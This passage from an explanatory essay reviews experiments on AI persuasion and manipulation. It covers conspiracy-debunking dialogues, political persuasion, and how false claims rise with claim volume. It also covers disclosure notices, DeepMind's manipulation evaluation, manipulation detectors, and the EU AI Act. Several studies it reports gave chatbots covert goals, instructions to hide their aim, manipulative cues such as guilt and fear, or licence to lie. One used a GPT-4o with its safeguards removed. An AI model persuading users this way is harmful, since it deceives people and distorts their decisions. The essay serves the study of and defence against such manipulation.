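If the nurse did ask about the charges, the chatbot could reply within seconds with a page of figures on fees, inflation and past growth. It would be giving her reasons, as a legitimate persuader should. But she could not check the figures during the conversation, and the chatbot might have included only those that favour the fund. Several large experiments suggest that chatbots change people's minds mainly by giving them many factual claims, some false.

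### Arguing with conspiracy believers

The first well-known result was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, using evidence suited to what each person had written, while a control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, equivalent to going from 80 per cent sure to 64 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*.

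In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

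Nyhan's support is valuable because most of the published follow-ups come from the original researchers. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, and most versions worked. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when conspiracy theories about it were still forming. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, had similar success with 1,224 people who believed such theories, and attribute the effect mainly to the factual content of the conversations.

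### Changing political opinions

Political questions are a harder test of fairness, because there is often no agreed truth for the chatbot to lead people towards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade people of particular positions on 707 political issues. They recruited 76,977 British adults, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to a model ended up about 9.4 points closer to its position on a 100-point scale than a control group who had no such conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

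Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They had about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random, so the two groups in each country could be compared. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports a shift of nearly four points in the United States after about six minutes of conversation, a larger effect than political advertisements usually have. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month.

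These results do not show how chatbots compare with skilled people. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 4,055 people discuss British policies by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a control group who had a non-political chat with an AI.

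| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it did not help them enough to catch up. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

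Most of these effects had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and typically talked for 14 minutes, whereas a voter at home might close the window after one message.

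### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight ways for AI to persuade people, such as telling stories and appealing to the user's moral values. Giving a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the user added less than half a point on average, though many people had expected AI to persuade by exploiting what it knew about each user.

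Nature Asia reports a similar result from Lin and colleagues' experiments, in which facts and evidence about policies persuaded voters more than arguments about the candidates' personalities did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. In the 2026 experiments, an AI working at full speed made about 37 such claims per conversation. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

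This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, but it is less conclusive about whether the facts are responsible. The slower AI made fewer claims, but it also wrote fewer words and left people waiting for replies, and any of these changes might have made it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which favours their explanation. A more direct test would compare long messages containing many facts with equally long ones containing few.

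### What happened to the truth

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it had other instructions.

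The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions in the study produced about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. A user would have seen six or seven inaccurate claims in one of these conversations, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The evidence suggests that lying does not make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of trying to produce many factual claims. A model that runs out of good evidence may turn to weaker evidence and then invent some.

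Instructing chatbots to be truthful does not completely prevent inaccurate claims. According to Nature Asia, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) worry that persuasive AI can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge and so spread errors unevenly, even when instructed to tell the truth.

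Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate misleading more thoroughly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans about a conspiracy theory the participants were unsure of, and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. The researchers let both versions lie. In a third experiment, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

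| Chatbot | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Ordinary version told to be truthful | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the truth had no clear advantage, and participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. But instructing the chatbot to be truthful removed about two thirds of its effect when it argued for the theories, while barely weakening its effect when it argued against them. A propagandist could leave that instruction out, although Costello and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

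### Weighing evidence or counting it

These results support two different views of the people who changed their minds. The hopeful view is that they responded to evidence. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Scientific American that the experiments on voters show that people do not reject facts just because they conflict with their beliefs. Many people who believed in conspiracy theories became less sure when patiently given evidence. People whom a chatbot had misled also responded to corrections, and after a second chatbot rebutted the false claims, their belief in the conspiracy theories fell below where it had started.

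The other view is that people are persuaded by the number of claims instead of scrutinizing them. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

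Hackenburg and colleagues mention several ways that making more claims could persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Being persuaded in either way would be fairly sensible if the claims were true. But people might also assume the case is strong because the list is long, without thinking much about the claims themselves.

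Opinions that people form with little thought tend to fade sooner, so if people had been swayed by the volume of the AI's claims without scrutinising them, its effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans'. This is only weak evidence for the hopeful view, because both remaining effects were so small.

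The two views are compatible. People seem to respond to whatever looks like evidence, and in these conversations they can rarely tell whether it is. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time people spend typing. The models also had instructions to concentrate on information that users were unlikely to know. This makes the conversation more interesting, but it also makes epistemic vigilance harder, because people have little to compare an unfamiliar claim with.

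Users can still consider whether the source is reliable, and a chatbot that has given them good recipes and fixed their spreadsheets may seem reliable. It would be harsh to call them gullible for believing it. But they then depend on the chatbot, or whoever wrote its instructions, to make sure that their sensible response leads them to a true belief.

### Thirty facts about a bypass

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about the proposed bypass, and it gives her thirty facts in fifteen minutes. There are three cases to consider.

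- *Accurate and balanced.* All thirty facts are true, and they include the noise, the cost and the children hit by lorries on the existing road.
- *Accurate and selective.* All thirty are true, but every one of them counts against the bypass.
- *Inaccurate.* All thirty count against the bypass, and nine are false.

The balanced chatbot seems to be arguing fairly, even if the resident can't check its claims. She has much less information than it does, but the same is true of anyone who consults an encyclopedia. If she ends up opposing the bypass, she will have considered the main reasons on both sides first.

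The selective chatbot, like the campaigner who never mentioned the accidents, can keep to the ten rules for a critical discussion as long as it answers honestly when the resident asks about lorries. But after thirty true facts on one side, she may think there is nothing left to ask, and in van Dijk's terms she has not been duly informed.

An AI may be able to mislead people just by choosing which true facts to present. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the truthful chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories made people believe them a little more, although about nine in ten of the theories would count as false by fact-checkers' standards. The 5.9 per cent of the chatbot's claims that were false may explain some of this effect, but true facts could have the same effect. For example, someone who wants to argue that a government is hiding something can truthfully describe secrets that it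 kept in the past.

The bypass chatbot's selection is unfair because it omits something that ought to affect the resident's decision. Balance doesn't require giving both sides equal time. For example, a chatbot that presents only the evidence against a flat earth leaves out very little that matters.

In the inaccurate case, the chatbot's false claims are enough to make its persuasion unfair. It may not be deception, which has to be deliberate. But a campaign group that knows its chatbot makes things up and uses it anyway is at least reckless, and on Baron's view recklessness is enough for manipulation.

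Klenk's test of indifference to reasons casts doubt on even the accurate chatbots in these experiments. The researchers assigned the chatbots their positions. In the conspiracy experiments, they assigned the same model at random to argue for or against a theory, so its side did not depend on the reasons. The participants also heard only one side, whereas a judge in court hears both.

Argyle makes this point in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, using Habermas's phrase "the unforced force of the better argument". She writes that we can expect the better argument to win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A second chatbot arguing for the bypass might help the resident more than a slower chatbot would. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models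 will argue for, so the resident might not be able to find a chatbot that argues for the bypass.

The experiments do not show how much of the persuasion was unfair, because the control groups either had no persuasive conversation or talked about something else. To find out, researchers would need to compare a one-sided chatbot with one that gave a balanced explanation of the same policy. If opinions moved nearly as far after the balanced explanation, most people would have changed their minds because they learned something about the policy.

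### Does it help to know?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some people saw a label naming an expert AI as the author, some saw a label naming a human expert, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the increase did not differ significantly between the groups.

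Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments much less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But ScienceUpFirst, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, reports that the debunking conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment on this question with 955 people.

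Telling people what the AI is trying to do has a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They chose these policies because people's opinions on them had moved easily in earlier research. The chatbot used the most persuasive instructions from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which include the sentence "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them."

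Opinions moved by 12.6 points in a group that saw no notice, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. The notice gave them almost no new information, since 98 or 99 per cent of people in every group already knew this. Opinions moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim, and who saw the actual instructions.

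This result gives some support to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. The chatbot said much the same things to everyone, but it was about half as persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. Everyone had also read that the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who can guess that somebody wants to persuade them may benefit from being told plainly. Concealing the aim gained the campaign about six points, while concealing that the speaker was an AI would have gained it very little.

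Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot say which part of the notice made the difference. Perhaps people sensibly gave less weight to evidence from an advocate, or perhaps they disliked learning that the chatbot had been told to be secretive. The third group reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments but not feeling angrier, which fits the first explanation better. The group also thought worse of the campaign and wanted stronger penalties for it. The effect might weaken after people had seen hundreds of such notices, and a dishonest campaign could write a false one.

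The third group's opinions still moved by 6.3 points, and Nature Asia notes that the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. If manipulation has to be hidden, there is much less reason to say that a chatbot manipulated these people. That seems right for someone who knew she was listening to an advocate, thought about the arguments and found them good, but wrong if nine of the thirty facts were false. She would have known from the notice to be careful, but like Barton and Sanford's readers, she would still have had to work out what to check.

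## Can manipulation by AI be measured?

To find out whether a chatbot is likely to manipulate people before releasing it, a company needs something it can count in a test. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They counted signs of manipulation in the model's replies and, separately, how many people changed their minds.

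### Attempts and results

The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong of trying to bypass someone's judgment, whether or not the attempt works. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. If a salesman invents a wave of burglaries to sell a widow an alarm, he does her process harm even if she doesn't believe him. If she believes him and pays too much for the alarm, he also does her outcome harm.

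Klenk disagreed with Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum about whether a failed attempt to fool someone counts as manipulation. A developer can record the attempt and its result separately, so it does not have to settle this question.

The researchers counted attempts by looking for *manipulative cues*, features of a message that they treat as signs of manipulation. They chose eight from a 2024 taxonomy by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, after asking experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which ones most threaten people's ability to decide for themselves. The table illustrates them with invented remarks by a chatbot arguing against a bypass.

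| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "If you stay silent, your neighbours' sleepless nights will be your fault." |
| Appeal to fear | "Within a year no child will be safe in this town." |
| Othering and maligning | "Only greedy developers and their friends want this road." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't trust what the local paper prints about it." |
| Doubt in one's own perception | "Are you sure the old road was ever busy? You may be misremembering." |
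| False promises | "Stop the bypass and your house will double in value." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else in your street has objected." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "You have to decide tonight." |

### Chatbots and cards

The researchers ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the three countries. In one British policy experiment, participants rated their support, from 0 to 100, for ending a tax break for private schools. About a third then read six cards with arguments for one side. The others discussed the policy with Gemini for at least five exchanges.

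In both groups that talked to Gemini, the model had a covert goal of winning people over to one side. For one group, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative cues. For the other, they didn't specify any cues and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

Participants then rated the policy again. They could also sign a petition and donate some of a £3 bonus to a fictional campaign group. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves people groggy and a slower one that does not. They could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred.

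The researchers counted someone as changing sides if she started on the opposite side from the model or the cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. If she started on the same side or exactly in the middle, they counted her belief as strengthened when she moved at least halfway from her starting point to the end of the scale. Someone who began at 60 would have to reach 80.

### Odds ratios

The study reports these results as *odds ratios*. Suppose that 20 of 100 people who read cards change sides, and 50 of 100 people who talk to a chatbot do. The odds of changing sides are the number who changed divided by the number who did not, which is 20/80, or 0.25, for the cards and 50/50, or 1, for the chatbot. Dividing 1 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 4, even though the chatbot changed only two and a half times as many minds as the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means the two did equally well, and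 a ratio below 1 means the cards did better.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the chatbot instructed to use cues, and the second is for the chatbot given only a goal. A dagger marks results that are not statistically distinguishable from those for the cards.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
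| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

In public policy, the chatbot instructed to use cues and the one given only a goal did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Among people who could change sides, about 49 per cent did so after talking to the chatbot with the instructions, 46 per cent after talking to the one without them, and 31 per cent after reading the cards.

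Gemini seems to have been most persuasive about finance, partly because the finance cards were so weak. Only 17 per cent of their readers strengthened their belief, compared with 47 per cent for the policy cards and 58 per cent for the health cards. The chatbot instructed to use cues strengthened the beliefs of 49 per cent of people in finance, 56 per cent in policy and 59 per cent in health. By this measure it did worst in finance, although its odds ratio there is by far the highest. The share of people it got to change sides was highest in finance, at 65 per cent.

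The health cards contained invented reviews, supposedly from focus groups, with titles such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" The finance cards summarised imaginary analysts' views. The researchers suggest that people may have found the reviews more appealing. They also suspect that Gemini's safety training on health kept it close to the information in its prompt and made it dull. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The chatbot given only a goal also strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

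The cards were not a neutral comparison, because they showed three made-up good reviews of one supplement and three made-up bad reviews of the other. An odds ratio near 1 might mean that the chatbot hardly influenced people, or that the reviews influenced them just as much.

### India, Britain and the United States

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to sign petitions, ask for advice or give up money in the policy and health experiments, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of twelve comparisons. The researchers conclude that a developer should test a model in the countries where people will use it.

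That advice is sensible, but these comparisons do not show that Gemini itself affected Indians differently. The researchers pooled people who had talked to the chatbots with people who had read the cards, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of whether they talked to a chatbot. The policies also differed between countries, with Indians discussing farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and gig workers' rights, and the British discussing private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition.

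### What the experiments measured

The researchers call their measure of success *persuasive efficacy* because it covers changes of mind caused by fair arguments as well as by manipulative cues. Suppose one participant learned from Gemini that young technology companies often go bankrupt, and another was scared by talk of ruin. The measure counts them equally if both then moved most of their imaginary money to the steady fund.

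*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the study, describes the risk as AI altering thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". The efficacy results do not isolate such changes. The experiments also did not measure outcome harm directly, since moving to the steady fund or supporting high-speed rail need not be bad for anyone. The researchers could not ethically do participants real harm, so they measured changes of belief and small commitments instead, which fall well below the legal thresholds for harm.

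Both chatbots in the comparison had a hidden goal, so under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account both may have manipulated people. The policy results therefore suggest only that telling a chatbot with a hidden goal to use cues gains it little. To test whether manipulation itself gains it little, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that announced its goal, or one that explained both sides.

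Even the chatbot instructed to use cues did not use them in most of its replies. The researchers' judge model detected at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of that chatbot's replies about policy, compared with 8.8 per cent for the chatbot given only a goal. The remaining replies presumably contained mostly ordinary arguments, as earlier experiments on fact-based persuasion would suggest.

In the health conversations, the instructions did seem to help. Among people who had started on the other side, 55 per cent changed sides with the instructed chatbot and 41 per cent with the other. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody can say whether the cues caused the difference. Participants also found the instructed chatbot more knowledgeable about health, which could explain it just as well.

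### Fear, guilt and blame

The researchers also checked whether people changed their minds more in conversations that contained particular cues. In the corrected version of the paper, which fixes a data-filtering error, people who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position or act on it. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions around them.

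The correlations do not show that fear protects people from persuasion. A chatbot may appeal to fear or guilt when someone is already resisting it. It may also be more likely to blame greedy developers when the user has already complained about them. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so they cannot rule out such explanations. They also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

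The study concludes more firmly that a developer cannot use cue counts to predict how persuasive a model will be. In public policy, one chatbot's replies contained cues more than three times as often as the other's, yet the two changed beliefs about equally often.

### What the eight cues leave out

The list of cues works quite well on the daughter's letter to her elderly father about his driving. She appeals to guilt by saying he will have to live with it, and presses him to conform by saying everyone in the family agrees. A strict judge might also count her mention of the children in the back of the car as an appeal to fear. Her message about the optician contains no cues, which matches most readers' verdict.

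The list is much worse at detecting influence that depends on what the speaker leaves out. The pension chatbot that praised the fund's growth and never mentioned the charges used none of the eight cues. The landlord also used none when he talked about a noisy bar to keep his visitor from thinking about the building site, a clear case of what Maillat and Oswald call context selection. The list would also miss a newspaper report of a candidate's acquittal under a headline about her parking fines. A chatbot that gives a resident thirty true facts against the bypass, and none for it, could have a cue rate of zero.

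The experiments give some evidence that people miss this sort of selection. After the policy conversations, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". The average was 3.70 for the chatbot with only a goal and 3.50 for the one with instructions to use cues, although the researchers had instructed both to argue for one side.

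Some of the definitions also cover fair remarks. The definition of false urgency mentions pressing people to decide by emphasising a limited time, but doesn't say the deadline must be false. A chatbot that urges a user to register before voting closes could fit it. An appeal to fear must exaggerate or invent a danger, so a true warning about a gas leak should not count, but a judge who has only the transcript has to know something about gas to tell the difference.

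The cue "doubt in one's environment" is the most awkward, because it includes questioning information from the news media or other institutions, which critical discourse analysts do as part of their work. In the days after the Madrid bombings, a chatbot that told Spanish voters to be careful about the government's claims that ETA was responsible would have been using this cue, but it would also have been giving good advice.

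A developer could also count omissions. People on both sides of the bypass dispute might list ten facts that anyone deciding about it should know, including the noise and the children hit by lorries. Researchers could then check how many of the ten a chatbot mentions without prompting, and whether it answers honestly about the rest when asked. This would at least distinguish a selective chatbot from a balanced one, but it would take much more work than counting cues because every subject needs its own list, and the two sides might never agree on the ten facts.

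### Why developers count cues anyway

Developers still have good reasons to count cues. Before a chatbot is released, they can reliably observe what it writes but not how it will affect its users. If trying to manipulate people is wrong even when it fails, attempts are worth recording. Counts can also show whether a new version of a model appeals to guilt more often than the old one, even if the judge is fairly inaccurate, provided it makes the same mistakes about both versions.

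The cue rates in the study moved in the expected direction when the instructions changed. The researchers also had Gemini talk to simulated users, with the following results:

| Instructions to the model | Replies with a cue, real users | Replies with a cue, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a covert goal and use cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide | not tested | 1.9% |

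The low figure for a model that was only helping someone decide suggests that the judge does not flag manipulation indiscriminately, and that a hidden goal is enough to make cues more common. But the rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real ones, probably because simulated and real users behave differently in conversation. A developer who tested a model only on simulated users could get quite a misleading figure.

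The judge's accuracy depends heavily on how hard the cases are. On a set of clear examples labelled by university experts, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then collected borderline replies, mostly ones that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked two people to label each. On these, the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, and people confirmed only about 70 per cent of the cues it reported. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so these lower figures don't measure its performance on ordinary replies.

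Experts also labelled a small number of the borderline replies. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with the laypeople was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable concept of the cues than laypeople have. Perhaps it has, but 0.15 is very low, and a more natural reading is that people have no settled idea of where fair warnings end and appeals to fear begin.

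### Detectors and changed minds

Other researchers have built *benchmarks*, standard tests that developers can run without recruiting participants. DarkBench, published by Kran and colleagues in 2025, tests single replies for manipulative design patterns such as flattery, sneaking and tactics that keep people using a product. The DeepMind researchers object that a benchmark cannot show whether a person would have changed her mind.

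Shen and colleagues tested this objection with the 1,035 conversations from their experiment on hidden goals. They call the resulting taxonomy and dataset PUPPET. The odds that someone moved towards a harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful goal. The researchers then had GPT-4o apply several existing detectors to the transcripts and calculated how strongly each detector's verdicts correlated with the size of people's changes in belief. A correlation of 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect one.

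| Detector | Designed for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PersuSafety: overall persuasiveness | Simulated attempts at persuasion | 0.137 |
| PersuSafety: any unethical strategy | Simulated attempts at persuasion | −0.023 |
| MentalManip | Film dialogue | −0.022 |
| CLAIM | Courtroom transcripts | 0.039 |
| AI-LieDar | Simulated conflicts between truth and usefulness | 0.007 |

Only the rating of overall persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak. Shen and colleagues conclude that the detectors classify language but do not predict what people will do. This agrees with the DeepMind finding that more cues did not lead to more success.

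However, their test is a little unfair to the detectors because it uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. A person who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's goal counts the same as one who moved 20 points towards it, and a detector of manipulation has no obvious reason to predict both. MentalManip also never claims that a manipulative line in a film works on the person hearing it.

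Shen and colleagues next asked four language models to predict each participant's final belief from the transcript and the participant's starting belief. The correlations with the real changes were between 0.38 and 0.46, much higher than for any of the detectors. But the predictions were still far off, with GPT-4o missing by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs changed by an average of 15.7 points, so predicting no change for any participant would have been almost as accurate.

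PUPPET's own list of 17 tactics includes some that the eight DeepMind cues leave out. One is framing, such as telling people how much they will save when one could equally tell them how much they stand to lose. Another is presenting one option as the default. A longer list catches more manipulation but also more honest talk. For example, PUPPET includes appeals to authority and to hope, and a doctor uses both when citing good research and telling a patient that he will probably recover.

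People also find it hard to agree on which tactic a chatbot is using. Two trained annotators gave the same label to 55 per cent of 98 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 for tactics and 0.80 for how strongly the chatbot was pursuing a hidden goal. The second figure is rough because they rated only 17 conversations for hidden goals, but it suggests that evaluators may do better to judge a chatbot's goal from a whole conversation than to label its sentences one by one.

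### Showing users the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an attempt to use the PUPPET list to protect people during a conversation. The researchers built an interface called DISARM and tested it on 488 Americans, who asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as money. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering people towards high-risk financial decisions.

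After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing the participant and which hidden goal it might serve.

The people who saw no disclosures moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's goal. Those who used DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. They also thought the chatbot was less ethical and its advice more biased.

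But they rarely confronted the chatbot about its motives. The researchers sorted 1,927 of these participants' messages and found that 40.5 per cent offered no resistance. People disputed what the chatbot had said in 28.4 per cent and challenged its intentions in only 4.6 per cent. One participant wrote, "I need objective advice, not flattery." People who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further towards its goal, but they may have gone along because they already agreed.

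DISARM's tags came from the chatbot's own plan, because the researchers instructed it to choose its tactic and goal before writing each reply. Someone using an ordinary chatbot has no access to such a plan, and DISARM's success does not show that software can recognise manipulation by reading a conversation. The researchers had first tried to detect tactics from the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49, while a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11.

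It is also unclear how much naming the tactics contributed, because participants learned at about the same time that the chatbot was manipulating them, how and why. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had roughly halved a chatbot's effect by revealing its hidden aim, without labelling any tactics. The reduction with DISARM was larger, but the two experiments used different chatbots, subjects and measures.

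All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how the tags would affect people's responses to an honest one. People might distrust any adviser whose replies came with warnings. If an unreliable detector tagged a true statement about an investment's high risk as an appeal to fear, the user might ignore the statement and invest.

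## What do laws and developers forbid, and how do real cases fare?

Suppose a company tests its chatbot before release and finds that one reply in ten appeals to guilt. Whether the company may still release it depends on the law, and perhaps on the rules of the developer that supplied the underlying model. Some of these rules forbid the appeal to guilt itself, while others apply only if it is likely to seriously harm someone.

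### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, these bans have been in place since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, in *Article 5*, paragraph 1(a), has four conditions:

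1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the nurse who asked a pension company's chatbot about her savings lives in the EU. The company had instructed the chatbot in its system prompt to mention charges only if customers asked, and she gave up a guaranteed income she would otherwise have kept. A regulator would have a fairly strong case, because the company deliberately misled her, this changed her decision, and she may be thousands of euros poorer in old age. If she had moved only €50, the same prompt would probably not break this article,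 though it might break the rules on selling pensions.

The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added. The European Audiovisual Observatory cites an example of a subliminal technique from the Commission's guidelines, a video that flashes images or words too quickly for viewers to notice. A ban on subliminal techniques alone would not have protected the nurse, because she could read every word on her screen.

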